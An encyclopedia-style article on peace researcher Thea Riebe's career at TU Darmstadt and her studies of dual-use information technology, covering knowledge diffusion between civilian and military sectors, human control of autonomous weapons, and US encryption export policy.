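# Thea Riebe: career and research on dual-use technology at TU Darmstadt

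## Education, doctorate and post at PEASEC

Thea Riebe is a German peace and conflict researcher with a doctorate in computer science. She works in the research group Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC) at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt). She studies dual-use information technology, which has both civilian and military uses, can become part of a weapon, or lends itself to misuse. Her research has covered artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons, encryption, and systems that search public social media posts for signs of cyberattacks. In her doctoral thesis, *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs* (2023), Riebe asked how researchers can assess the risks of such information and communication technologies (ICTs).

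### From peace studies to computer science

According to her PEASEC staff page, Riebe earned a master's degree in International Studies / Peace and Conflict Studies, studying at Goethe University Frankfurt, TU Darmstadt and the University of Lausanne. As a student, she assisted Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science and technology, at IANUS, TU Darmstadt's Interdisciplinary Working Group on Science, Technology and Security.

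In his foreword to Riebe's thesis, her supervisor, Christian Reuter, traces IANUS back to an Initiative for Disarmament that began at the university in 1979 and opposed the deployment of medium-range and cruise missiles in Europe. IANUS followed in 1988, and its members worked mostly on the natural sciences, especially physics. In 2017 IANUS became a network of researchers, and PEASEC started under Reuter in the computer science department to combine computing with peace and security research. According to PEASEC's project page for *CYLENCE*, the group begins with empirical studies, then does technical research, and then evaluates the result in the field where people will use it.

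Riebe joined PEASEC in October 2017. Until 2021 she also worked at the University of Siegen on KontiKat, a project on how civil society and businesses can use social and technical networks to keep functioning in a disaster. Two further projects contributed to her thesis. One of them, "IT Research of Concern", dealt with dual-use risks in software development and combined Nordmann's philosophy and history of technology with PEASEC's computer science. TU Darmstadt's Forum for Interdisciplinary Research funded it.

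The larger project was CYWARN, which served computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which warn of and respond to cyber incidents. PEASEC's *CYWARN* describes a planned demonstrator that would automatically collect data from public and closed sources, check their credibility and rank them by urgency. The teams could then write warnings for citizens, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. The German research ministry provided 2 million euros for three years from 1 October 2020, according to the launch announcement by ATHENE, a German cybersecurity research centre. Riebe's thesis gives 2023 as the end of the project, but her staff page gives 2024. She submitted the thesis in September 2022, when she could only give the planned date, so the staff page is probably right and the project ran over.

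She defended the thesis on 7 November 2022 for the degree of Dr. rer. nat., a doctorate in the natural sciences. Reuter and Nordmann were the referees. The other examiners, listed in the notice of the defence in PEASEC's *Technology Assessment of Dual-Use ICTs*, came from computer science and business informatics. Hers was PEASEC's second doctorate.

Riebe stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. In September 2023 TU Darmstadt hosted Science Peace Security '23, an interdisciplinary conference on the role of technology in war and on arms control. She and Reuter wrote the editorial for a special section of conference papers, published in 2025 in the journal *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*. The three papers cover investigations of chemical weapons use in Syria, media coverage of chemical attacks in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, and nuclear safeguards, a topic closer to the earlier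 work of IANUS than to her own.

Her own projects had meanwhile moved towards online abuse. CYLENCE, which ran from August 2023 to July 2026, aimed to help police and prosecutors detect and handle cyberbullying and hate speech across different media. The planned tools included a dashboard for investigators, and a browser plug-in and a smartphone app for citizens to report abuse. In the summer of 2025 Riebe visited the University of Glasgow to work with Simone Stumpf, a professor of responsible and interactive AI, on ways for users to steer a model that classifies hate speech.

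In an interview with ATHENE (2026) on 9 March 2026, Riebe described herself as a postdoctoral researcher at PEASEC and said she would coordinate a new project, CYNTRA, with her colleague Marc-André Kaufhold from July 2026. CYNTRA is meant to give reporting centres and law enforcement agencies an AI system for sorting hate speech. Riebe is responsible for the part that lets experts at these organisations check the system's classifications, find its errors and improve it with their own data. The team plans case studies in Germany and the United Kingdom (emergenCITY, *ATHENE Project CYNTRA*). PEASEC still listed Riebe among its staff in late August 2026.

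### Three meanings of dual-use

Riebe introduces the dual-use problem with examples such as the large-scale synthesis of ammonia, which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed around 1910. It helped create the explosives industry, and it is still the basis of most of the fertiliser that feeds half the world's population. She argues that societies can neither simply ban such an invention nor ignore its risks.

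The meaning of "dual-use" is disputed. Riebe works with three definitions and sorts them by whose security each one protects. She takes this approach from critical security studies, which examines how an issue comes to count as a security matter.

The European Union and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, apply the term "dual-use" to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. The concern is national security, as a state fears that a rival will gain military superiority or upset deterrence.

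In 2010, the philosopher John Forge proposed a different test. He counts a piece of knowledge, a technology or an artefact as dual-use if weapons were not its main purpose but there is a sufficiently high risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a sufficiently great threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. This test is also meant to protect national security, but it covers threats from terrorist groups as well as from other states.

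The third definition comes from the life sciences, where new methods of gene editing and research on viruses set off a long debate in the 2000s. The World Health Organization, building on the work of American biosecurity advisers, uses the term "dual use research of concern" for research that aims at a benefit but that others might easily misapply to do harm. This definition puts the people who might be harmed first. Riebe connects it with human security, the idea that the safety of individuals should not come second to the military concerns of states. She takes this idea from the political scientist Mary Kaldor.

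Whether image recognition, software that identifies what a picture shows, counts as dual-use depends on the definition. The civilian-or-military definition covers the whole field, because the same methods can sort medical scans and find tanks in satellite photographs, and the concern is which states acquire it. Under Forge's definition, each system has to be assessed separately. A small program that follows moving vehicles from a cheap drone could well end up in a weapon, perhaps one that an armed group builds in a workshop, while a program that grades tumours in tissue samples is very unlikely to. Face recognition in a railway station may also fall outside Forge's definition, since it can do harm without a weapon. The beneficial-or-harmful definition does cover it, because a police force that installs it to find missing children can also use it to follow protesters.

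The choice of definition for dual use determines what a regulator will look at. Riebe cites the ethicist David Resnik's warning that too wide a definition takes in harmless science and no longer helps anyone find the dangerous cases, while too narrow a definition leads policymakers to overlook whatever lies outside it. She keeps all three definitions and uses each where it fits. This is sensible for a field as mixed as computing, but a finding under one definition does not carry over to the others. For example, a technology that rarely passes from civilian to military research may still do a great deal of harm to civilians.

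### Technology assessment and its difficulties

The thesis uses the framework of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society. The practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s, and from 1972 to 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment published studies for Congress and the public. Riebe follows the philosopher Armin Grunwald, for whom its practical aims are to advise policymakers, engage in public debate and contribute to making the technology. Assessors ask whether an effect is intended, desired or expected, and whether it is a main or a side effect. Riebe places dual-use among the unintended side effects. A technology that works well and is safe to use can still do harm in a setting its makers did not have in mind.

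Such harm is hard to see early on. In 1980 David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Early on, the developers of a face recognition system can easily decide which data to collect and which functions to leave out, but they do not yet know who will buy it. Ten years later the buyers are known, but the system is hard to change because airports and police forces depend on it.

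Nordmann doubts that there is a right moment, neither too early nor too late. He prefers to study the wishes and visions that drive a technology, for instance in popular culture or political bodies. Riebe cites him with approval, but most of her own studies are more practical. In some, she looks for early signs that knowledge is passing between civilian and military research. In others, she makes the assessment part of a system's design, while its builders can still change it. Neither method removes the dilemma, because the first detects only transfers that have already begun and the second depends on designers being able to anticipate misuse.

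Herbert Lin, an American specialist in cyber policy, has a more basic objection. He argued in 2016 that information technology is not dual-use in the way that physics, chemistry and biology are, because information and communication are general-purpose, and that it is hard to imagine meaningful controls like those in these fields. If nearly everything that armies and hospitals do runs on software, the dual-use label no longer distinguishes anything.

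Riebe accepts that information technology is difficult to govern because it has so many purposes. She assesses one technology at a time rather than information technology as a whole, because the effects of an innovation depend on its features and area of application. She also considers the comparison of information technology with weapons of mass destruction a common exaggeration. Malicious software resembles biological weapons in some ways, since both are hard to attribute, attract weaker parties and can cause damage that nobody can fully predict. But robots and data analysis carry other risks, so the rules biologists have developed for their own research cannot cover all of computing. Dual-use questions also arise in engineering. In a survey by Shannon Oltmann, which Riebe cites, 11% of senior editors at engineering and technology journals reported that they had had to consider such questions.

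This answers half of Lin's objection. States have restricted the export of encryption as a dual-use good for decades, so the label can apply to a single information technology. Lin's doubt about whether such controls achieve anything remains until someone examines the record of a particular control. Riebe, Reuter and their colleague Stefka Schmid have since kept to the case-by-case approach. The textbook chapter *Dual-Use Information Technology* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2024) explains the concepts through encryption, intrusion software and AI, and *Creative Uses of IT* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2026) does the same in a handbook on conflict and health.

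### One question, eight papers

The main question of the thesis is how to assess the dual-use risks of ICTs for monitoring, governance and design. Monitoring, governance and design each have a sub-question and rely on one of the three definitions.

| Part | Sub-question | Definition of dual-use | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which methods are suitable for tracking the diffusion of dual-use innovations, that is, their passage from one sector to another? | Civilian or military | Two: careers on LinkedIn; AI patents |
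| Governance | How do states govern dual-use technologies when different kinds of security pull against each other? | Part of a weapon | Two: autonomous weapons; US rules on encryption |
| Design | How can value-sensitive design, which turns the values of everyone a system affects into requirements, help to prevent harmful use? | Beneficial or harmful | Four: open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available data) for cybersecurity |

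The eight papers appeared in peer-reviewed journals and conference proceedings between 2020 and 2023 and made up about a quarter of Riebe's 31 publications by then. All have co-authors, so the thesis includes a statement of who did what, which all the authors confirmed.

Reuter co-authored all eight papers and advised on them as supervisor. Schmid co-authored the two papers on diffusion and the one on autonomous weapons. She coded the LinkedIn profiles, and for the other two papers she found the material, developed the categories and coded the documents. She is the first author of the patent study. Riebe led the research design of all three, worked out how to tell civilian from defence research in the LinkedIn data, and drew out the implications for technology assessment and design.

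In 2020, Kaufhold became the first person to complete a doctorate at PEASEC. PEASEC named him as the project manager of CYWARN when the project began. He co-wrote the study of German CERTs, a population survey on open-source intelligence and the paper on an alert system for cyber threats. In the CERT study, Riebe handled the first ten interviews and 25 documents herself, and Kaufhold analysed a second round of five interviews.

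Some colleagues contributed to single studies. Julian Bäumler did the literature review, interviews and focus group for a paper on the values at stake in open-source intelligence, and Tom Biselli did the statistics for the survey. Two of Riebe's former students, Philipp Imperatori and Tristan Wirth, did large shares of the work on their studies. Imperatori researched the history of the encryption rules, and Wirth programmed the alert system. Philipp Kühn added the discussion of cryptographic innovations to Imperatori's history. In most of the papers, with the CERT interviews the clearest exception, Riebe had the initial idea, led the design of the study and wrote or shaped the interpretation, while colleagues gathered or coded much of the material.

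## Measuring the flow of technology between civilian and military research

If civilian advances in AI pass quickly into weapons, governments have to start controlling them early, perhaps during basic research, but if the transfer is slow, they can wait and regulate the weapons themselves. Riebe therefore begins with monitoring. She adapts a framework by Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons, who put monitoring before risk assessment and governance.

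Economists have often studied the flow of know-how from military research to civilian industry. Governments like to use this flow as an argument for spending on military research. In 2017 Jon Schmid argued that the culture, market structure and policy environment of the defence industry hinder it. In AI, commercial companies do much of the research, so other scholars expect defence firms to draw on civilian work. Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter tested Jon Schmid's argument using careers and the newer expectation about AI using patents.

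### Job changes as a sign of knowledge transfer

The usual way to trace knowledge is through patents. Each patent cites earlier ones to show what is new about the invention, and economists treat a citation as a sign that knowledge has passed on. But patents appear late and leave out know-how that people have not written down. *Measuring Spillover Effects from Defense to Civilian Sectors* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) instead tracks people who change jobs, because an engineer who leaves an arms manufacturer for a car maker takes her knowledge with her.

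They searched the career network LinkedIn for people in Germany who worked or had worked for Hensoldt, Krauss-Maffei Wegmann or Rheinmetall, three large arms companies. The search returned 1,100 results, and they coded the first 513 by hand. They counted only positions that lasted more than six months between January 2009 and March 2019, and left out internships. Everyone in the sample had finished their education by 2016, so they had had time to change jobs. Together these people had held 1,926 positions at 113 companies. In a short German version of the study, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2021) add that they chose people who worked in research and development.

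They classified the employers using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) list of the 100 largest arms producers. A company counted as defence if arms made up more than half of its sales, or if it sold more than $840 million in arms, enough for a place on the list. Otherwise it counted as civilian. Where they found no sales figures, they judged a company by its products, partners and declared industries.

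The rule is hard to apply to companies that do both civilian and military work. The later patent study uses the same rule and classes Airbus as a defence company, so a move from its military aircraft to its airliners would not count as a crossing. ThyssenKrupp was the second-largest German arms seller on SIPRI's list and would pass the turnover test, but Riebe and colleagues treated it as mainly civilian and left it out of their search because arms made up only 4% of its sales.

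For each person they then calculated a ratio, *v*:

*v* = number of defence positions ÷ number of all positions

A hypothetical engineer spends 18 months at Rheinmetall, seven years at a car parts maker and nearly two years at Hensoldt. She also did a three-month internship, which does not count. Two of her three positions are in defence, so *v* = 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67, and she belongs to the group that worked mostly in defence, although she spent most of the decade in a civilian job. The ratio would be the same if she had started at the car parts maker and then moved to Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, even though she would then have taken no knowledge out of the defence industry. Riebe and colleagues acknowledge that later work should look at the length of each job and the direction of each move.

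Half the sample, 257 people, had worked only in defence (*v* = 1). Another 154 had a ratio of at least 0.5 but below 1, and 102 had worked mostly in civilian companies. The defence-only group averaged 3.24 job changes, compared with 4.02 in the middle group and 4.61 in the mostly civilian group. Riebe and colleagues concluded that defence employees move less and that little knowledge spills over into civilian industry. They found this consistent with a 2011 patent study by Acosta, Coronado and Marín, in which only 16.8% of the citations to German military patents came from civilian patents.

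The difference between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall average of 3.75 "changes" is 1,926 positions divided by 513 people, so the figures seem to count jobs held rather than changes between them. Everyone in the sample had worked for an arms company, so anyone with a single job has a ratio of 1. Being in the middle group requires at least two jobs, and being in the mostly civilian group requires at least three. Some of the rise in the averages therefore comes from how the groups are defined rather than from what people in the defence industry do.

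Half of the people sampled had never left defence, while the other half had held at least one civilian job within ten years. Without a figure for another industry, it is hard to say whether that share is high or low. Riebe and colleagues drew a control group of 62 people from civilian companies but report no separate results for it. The sample is also not random, because it came from the first 513 results of a LinkedIn search, which the site's algorithm ranks.

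Riebe and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know how many employees of these companies use LinkedIn, have to trust that the profiles are accurate, and cannot tell how much knowledge moves with a person. They have ethical doubts too, because users did not publish their careers for this purpose and a combination of job titles can identify someone even in anonymised data. In the German version, they recommend that future studies rely less on personal data and concentrate on particular technologies, companies or projects.

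### AI patents and weapons patents

The second paper does concentrate on one technology, AI. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) studied how far AI had spread between civilian and defence research in the European Union. They searched the Espacenet database for patents from EU member states between January 2008 and June 2018. They identified AI patents by the class G06N, which covers computer systems based on special computational models, and weapons and ammunition patents by the classes F41 and F42. They found 5,365 patents, 724 of which cited other patents, with 2,438 citations in all.

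Of these citations, 524 came from AI patents and 1,890 from weapons patents; the origin of the remaining 24 is unknown. No citation linked an AI patent with a weapons patent in either direction. Schmid and colleagues therefore found no support for the idea that AI passes easily from civilian industry into weapons.

Because patent classes describe an invention but not who made it, Schmid and colleagues also built a network of the companies behind the German patents and the patents these cited. They classified each company the same way as in the LinkedIn study. The most active applicants mostly cited themselves or companies of their own kind. Rheinmetall, for example, cited 231 of its own patents. Schmid and colleagues report "almost no diffusion between civilian and military companies".

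Their own figures are less clear. A chart in the appendix to Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) sorts 804 pairs of citing and cited companies by the direction in which knowledge passed:

| Knowledge passed from | AI patents | Weapons patents |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian to civilian company | 93 | 72 |
| Civilian to defence company | 12 | 0 |
| Defence to civilian company | 3 | 101 |
| Defence to defence company | 1 | 522 |

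The text of the paper mentions the 3 pairs but not the 12 or the 101, although the 12 are the kind of transfer the study was meant to find. Defence companies appear as recipients in only 13 of the AI pairs, and in 12 of these the knowledge came from a civilian company. The numbers are tiny, and an AI patent held by Airbus may well concern airliners. Still, the figures suggest that the few defence companies with AI patents built mostly on civilian work.

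The 101 pairs also need careful interpretation, because a patent in a weapons class may not be for a weapon. One of the best-connected companies in the network, for example, makes airbags, which inflate using a small explosive charge.

### What military and civilian texts value

Schmid and colleagues also examined whether military and civilian developers share the same values. They based the comparison on the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines require AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and list values such as safety, accuracy, privacy, human dignity and explainability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results.

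The texts came from the Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation (IOSB), a German institute that works for both civilian clients and the armed forces. The researchers chose 13 freely available documents, seven on military and six on civilian work. They range from web pages and a product flyer to scientific papers on drone swarms, surgery and automated driving. The researchers coded the values in the documents and counted the words that stood for each value.

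In her thesis, Riebe reports that words for explainability occur 7 times in the military texts and 76 times in the civilian ones, while words for robustness occur 13 times in the military texts and once in the civilian ones. These counts are not adjusted for the length of the texts, which neither the thesis nor the paper gives. The civilian texts may well be longer, since they include three full scientific papers and the military texts include two.

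The counts for all 25 categories in the table add up to 1,069 words in the military texts and 2,132 in the civilian ones. As a rough correction for this difference, the last two columns below give each value's share of the corresponding total.

| Value | Military, count | Civilian, count | Military, per 1,000 value words | Civilian, per 1,000 value words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 7 | 76 | 7 | 36 |
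| Robustness | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 25 | 47 | 12 |
| Safety and security | 32 | 29 | 30 | 14 |
| Assistance to humans | 76 | 601 | 71 | 282 |

The gap in explainability shrinks from elevenfold to about fivefold, and the gap in robustness grows. The contrast therefore remains, but it is based on very few documents, and the robustness figure for the civilian texts is based on a single occurrence. One long paper on surgery or driving can determine the result for a whole row.

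Some of the coding is also doubtful. Schmid and colleagues illustrate explainability with a quote from a paper on automated driving that praises the "expressiveness" of a path-planning method. In that field the word usually means that a method can represent many different paths, which has little to do with explainability. They also use the same paper as an example of robustness in military work, although the appendix lists it as civilian. A better example of explainability is a civilian paper on recognising how groups of people behave, which calls it essential that humans can understand the system's reasoning.

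Schmid and colleagues do not claim that their 13 documents are representative. They suggest that developers who move a system between civilian and military settings have to adapt it to different priorities, and that this affects how it spreads. That is plausible because a hospital may want to know why a system raised an alarm, while an army may care more that it still works when a sensor fails. Schmid and colleagues also criticise the guidelines for overlooking companies and institutes that serve both sectors, and want the guidelines to take military uses into account.

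### Do few citations mean little diffusion?

The Fraunhofer institute gives reason to doubt patents as a measure of this flow. When civilian and military projects are housed together, researchers can pass knowledge between them in conversation, which patents don't record. Schmid and colleagues accept this and advise assessors to look at transfers among businesses and research bodies instead of patents.

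Even when an invention is patented, the patent may not show where its AI came from. Suppose a company patents a missile that recognises its target with a neural network, a type of program that learns from examples. To show what is new, the company has to distinguish its missile from earlier ones with similar guidance. The patent may not mention any patent on neural networks in general, although the missile could not work without them.

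Many inventions are missing from patent data. Schmid and colleagues point out that states can keep patents secret, which matters most for the weapons at issue. Companies may also protect software through copyright or as a trade secret, or rent machine learning as a service instead of developing it. In Europe a mathematical method is not patentable as such, and much AI research appears as papers and free code.

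The sample also leaves out robotics and aerospace patents, where one might expect to find drones, and every patent that cited no other, which removed 87% of the original set. According to the paper, Japan, the United States and China file many more AI patents than the EU. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, so a search that stops in June 2018 probably misses the newest inventions of the period. The study shows that European weapons patents from 2008 to 2018 did not openly cite AI patents. It cannot show that the armed forces and their suppliers did without civilian AI, and it does not cover the large language models that spread after 2022.

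Armed forces have since begun to buy such models as finished products. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military and administrative tasks. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini to its roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff. These cases are American, and using Gemini to draft a report does not put AI into a weapon. But they show that civilian research can reach military use through purchased access to software, without producing any patents for a study to count.

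In her thesis, Riebe states the result of the two studies more cautiously than the papers do. She writes that diffusion is low, or at least not yet visible in patent citations, and that where it occurs, it begins inside organisations. She proposes combining patents with scientific publications, social media and the analysis of values, and assessing new information technologies regularly, as expert committees already do in the life sciences. The EU has supported a similar tool, TIM Dual-use, which searches patents, scientific abstracts and descriptions of EU projects for centres of dual-use research. Detecting a defence ministry's purchase of a commercial model would also require searching procurement contracts.

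## Rules for autonomous weapons, encryption and AI

In the governance part of her thesis, Riebe examines autonomous weapons, for which states have not agreed on international rules, and encryption, which the United States has regulated for decades. She has since studied how arms manufacturers describe human control and written with Schmid and Reuter about the rules for spyware and AI.

### What states said about human control in 2018

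States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which regulates landmines and blinding lasers. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", the contested demand that people keep real control over a weapon's use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020) asked which values participants in the debate wanted such weapons to respect.

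They collected 43 documents around two meetings of government experts in April and August 2018. Of these, 31 are CCW documents, mostly working papers and statements by states. Four are US military documents, and eight are press articles or company announcements, including an interview with the head of iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners.

They then marked 1,176 passages about people and machines and placed each on a scale. The scale runs from treating technology as if it had human traits, such as the authority to decide, to demanding meaningful human control. The counts below are calculated from the shares given in the paper.

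| How the passage describes people and machines | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology has human-like traits | 225 | 19.1% |
| Technology is a driving force | 97 | 8.3% |
| People and machines interact, with neither on top | 274 | 23.3% |
| People stand above machines | 291 | 24.8% |
| People control machines | 251 | 21.3% |
| People have meaningful control | 38 | 3.2% |

Riebe and colleagues conclude that the dominant view was human superiority over machines. Passages expressing this view make up 49% of the total, and those that favour the autonomy of technology make up 27%. But only 38 passages refer to meaningful human control. The states that supported such control were those that wanted a ban, such as Pakistan and Brazil. Estonia called "control" and "judgment" flexible terms and denied that a new norm of international law was emerging. In a joint paper, Estonia and Finland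 argued that people need not exercise control at the moment a weapon uses force.

The 49% is therefore weak evidence of support for regulation, because a government that merely assumes commanders will stay in charge counts towards it as much as one that wants a treaty. Western countries are also over-represented in the sample, which Riebe and colleagues defend on the grounds that these countries dominated the debate. They advise against treating the frequencies as absolute and suggest having several researchers code the texts in parallel.

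They also counted references to 23 values. "Time" had the most, with 77, but this figure is too high because the code also counted phrases such as "in the meantime". "Predictability" had 74 and "reliability" 70. "Intervention", a person's ability to step in and stop the machine, had only 21, although campaigners consider it essential to meaningful control.

The difference between predictability and intervention matters more. A landmine is fairly predictable, since it explodes when someone steps on it, but nobody can intervene to stop it. An army can establish how predictable a weapon is by testing it before buying it. Intervention requires a working connection during the attack, which an enemy may jam, and enough time to use it, which slows the attack.

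To see which values are mentioned together, Riebe and colleagues split the texts into 230 pieces and looked for words that tend to appear in the same ones. Words for predictability tend to appear with words for reliability (78%) and with "human control" (43%). Words for efficiency tend to appear with "war" (58%) and "cost" (34%), but not with control or ethics. They describe these figures as shares of a word's occurrences, but the usual function for this in the R package they used, tm, returns correlations, so 78% probably means a correlation of 0.78. The pattern still supports their advice that developers have to weigh the speed of an attack against the time someone needs to stop it.

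### Identifying a target and selecting it

The experts focused on a weapon's "critical functions", especially selecting and attacking targets. The United Kingdom objected that these terms were unclear. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts detecting, identifying and tracking a target as part of "selecting" it. Other passages treat identification as an earlier step, which a machine may perform as long as a person authorises the launch.

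Some weapons leave no room for this distinction because they identify and select a target in the same step. The summary report of the meetings describes a munition that scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. If it detects a target, it activates its warhead; otherwise it destroys itself.

Even when an operator makes the final choice, it can be hard to say whether a person or the software selected the target. Suppose software examines 40 vehicles in a drone's video and marks three as tanks. The operator picks one of the three and so formally selects the target, but she never considers the other 37, and she may be unable to tell whether the three are really tractors. A rule that reserves only the final choice for people would leave most of the selection to the software. Riebe and colleagues therefore recommend that states agree on separate definitions for selecting and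 attacking.

They also recommend that a weapon not fire automatically once it has identified a target. The operator should have to confirm or refuse each attack on a screen that shows how the system detected the target, and should have enough time and training to decide.

The United States had already pointed out a weakness of such a button in its working paper. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still be "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". Riebe and colleagues call this problem automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine suggests. They hope that active confirmation will reduce it, but their study is based on documents and cannot show whether it does.

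The engineer Mary Cummings, whom they cite, raises another objection. She argues that letting a system select targets complies with humanitarian law if it does so more precisely than people, because commanders under stress make mistakes. This is a serious argument for weapons tested in realistic conditions, but it does not settle who is responsible for the mistakes that remain.

### What arms manufacturers promise

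While states negotiate the rules for autonomous weapons, companies build the weapons and describe them to buyers. In *Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare*, Riebe, Gonsior, Reichert and colleagues (2025) analysed the content of marketing by twenty defence firms and found three main narratives. The first is that autonomy gives armies an advantage, the second concerns the role of people in future wars, and the third presents people and machines as a team.

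They argue that the firms adapt these narratives in anticipation of emerging norms on human control, and so influence what others expect of that control. They conclude that, without specifications and ways to verify them, nothing indicates that the control will be meaningful.

A specification would have to state, for example, how many seconds an operator has to decide, what she sees, and whether the weapon can still fire when the connection fails. Verification is harder because a software update can remove the confirmation step without changing anything an inspector could see from outside.

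Armin Papperger, the head of Rheinmetall, told the news agency dpa that a person always decides whether his company's systems use force, according to StratPost's *Rheinmetall CEO Urges Human Control of AI Weapons*. He also wants an ethics council or a UN resolution to set limits, because he says no company or individual should decide such questions alone. This suggests that the industry does not simply resist regulation. But Riebe and her co-authors doubt assurances like his, because outsiders cannot check them.

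The United States uses a different standard. A Defense Department directive reissued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts this with the British formula of "appropriate human oversight". The word "appropriate" is practical because it can cover both a ship's gun that may have seconds to stop an incoming missile and officers who can deliberate for hours before they attack a building. But it also leaves each armed force to judge its own weapons, so it needs specifications as much as "meaningful" does.

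People can also lose control over weapons that are not fully autonomous. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* warns of AI systems that advise on targets and shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. The operator still approves each strike but has less time to question the advice.

### The UN talks after November 2026

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's member states agreed in Geneva to continue their talks. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) calls the result a watered-down agreement that leaves open whether future measures will be binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine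 accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Because the CCW works by consensus, a majority cannot impose a treaty.

Eight years after the meetings that Riebe and her colleagues studied, states still have not turned their common language about human control into a binding rule. They can agree that people should be in charge but disagree about what that requires of a weapon and whether anyone may enforce it.

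Riebe addressed such deadlocks in a 2023 interview for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks*. She cited the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In her view, they show that scientists can contribute to arms control and build confidence even during political conflict. She also said that, on ethical rules for the interaction between people and AI, "we are far from the definition of common norms".

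The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had promoted exchanges in which states explain their cybersecurity strategies and the threats they perceive. Riebe also wanted more dialogue among IT security experts on how to assess risks, defend against attacks and make infrastructure more resilient. Such contacts can reduce misunderstandings, but they cannot overcome a veto by a government that already understands the proposal.

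### Encryption: from munitions list to surveillance

Encryption, unlike autonomous weapons, has a long record of regulation. For the thesis, Riebe, Philipp Kühn, Philipp Imperatori and Reuter studied US encryption policy from 1990 to 2021 and compared the export rules with the government's surveillance practices.

At the start of the period, the United States listed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. From 1992 the government made it easier to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In January 1997 the student Ian Goldberg found such a key in three and a half hours by trying keys on about 250 computers.

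The government also tried to keep its ability to read strongly encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for telephones, which used 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of a chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority. Developers and civil rights activists protested against this arrangement, called key escrow, in what became known as the "crypto wars". In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the escrow while still using the chip's encryption, and the plan failed.

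In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the list of dual-use goods. Companies could now export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way to recover the keys. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as many attempts to guess as a 40-bit one. In 2000 the government dropped most limits on key length for retail products.

Millions of people then entrusted their messages to a few large American companies. Many services encrypted messages only on the way to the company, which could read them on its own servers. An agency could therefore get the data from the company without breaking the encryption. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting data from such companies since 2007 through a programme called PRISM. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages, because only the sender and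 the recipient can decrypt them, but the company may still know who writes to whom and when.

Riebe and her co-authors conclude that by relaxing the rules for mass communication services, the United States helped the spread of companies that its agencies could then use for surveillance. The sequence of events fits this conclusion but does not prove that the government relaxed the rules to enable surveillance. American software companies had been losing business to foreign competitors, which was reason enough to relax them.

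Export controls are harder to enforce on encryption than on machines, because encryption is mathematics that anyone can publish. In the 1990s supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers abroad scanned it. Weakening encryption for export can also harm the country that requires it. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could force connections to use it.

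This largely supports Herbert Lin's doubt that information technology can be meaningfully controlled, at least for mass-market products. The controls delayed strong encryption in widely sold software for several years, but could not keep it from determined users, including the people governments worried about most.

### Matching the rule to the stage of research

If export control comes too late for some technologies, regulators need other instruments. In their 2026 handbook chapter, *Creative Uses of IT*, Riebe and colleagues use Tucker's range of measures, from awareness training for researchers to legally binding export controls. During basic research, they favour training and other mild measures that preserve researchers' freedom. As a technology gets closer to becoming a product, its harmful uses become easier to judge and the rules can be stricter. Their 2024 textbook chapter makes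 nearly the same case but does not open with the war in Ukraine.

The scheme suits technologies that take years to get from the laboratory to the market. Software can skip these stages, because people may start using a program as soon as a researcher publishes it. Governing software therefore has to rely more on awareness training, although such training is not binding.

Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences and extracts data. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added the systems used to build, deliver and operate it to their control lists. The EU followed and required individual export licences, which member states are supposed to refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the product for internal repression. The Turkish government still used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had not approved its export.

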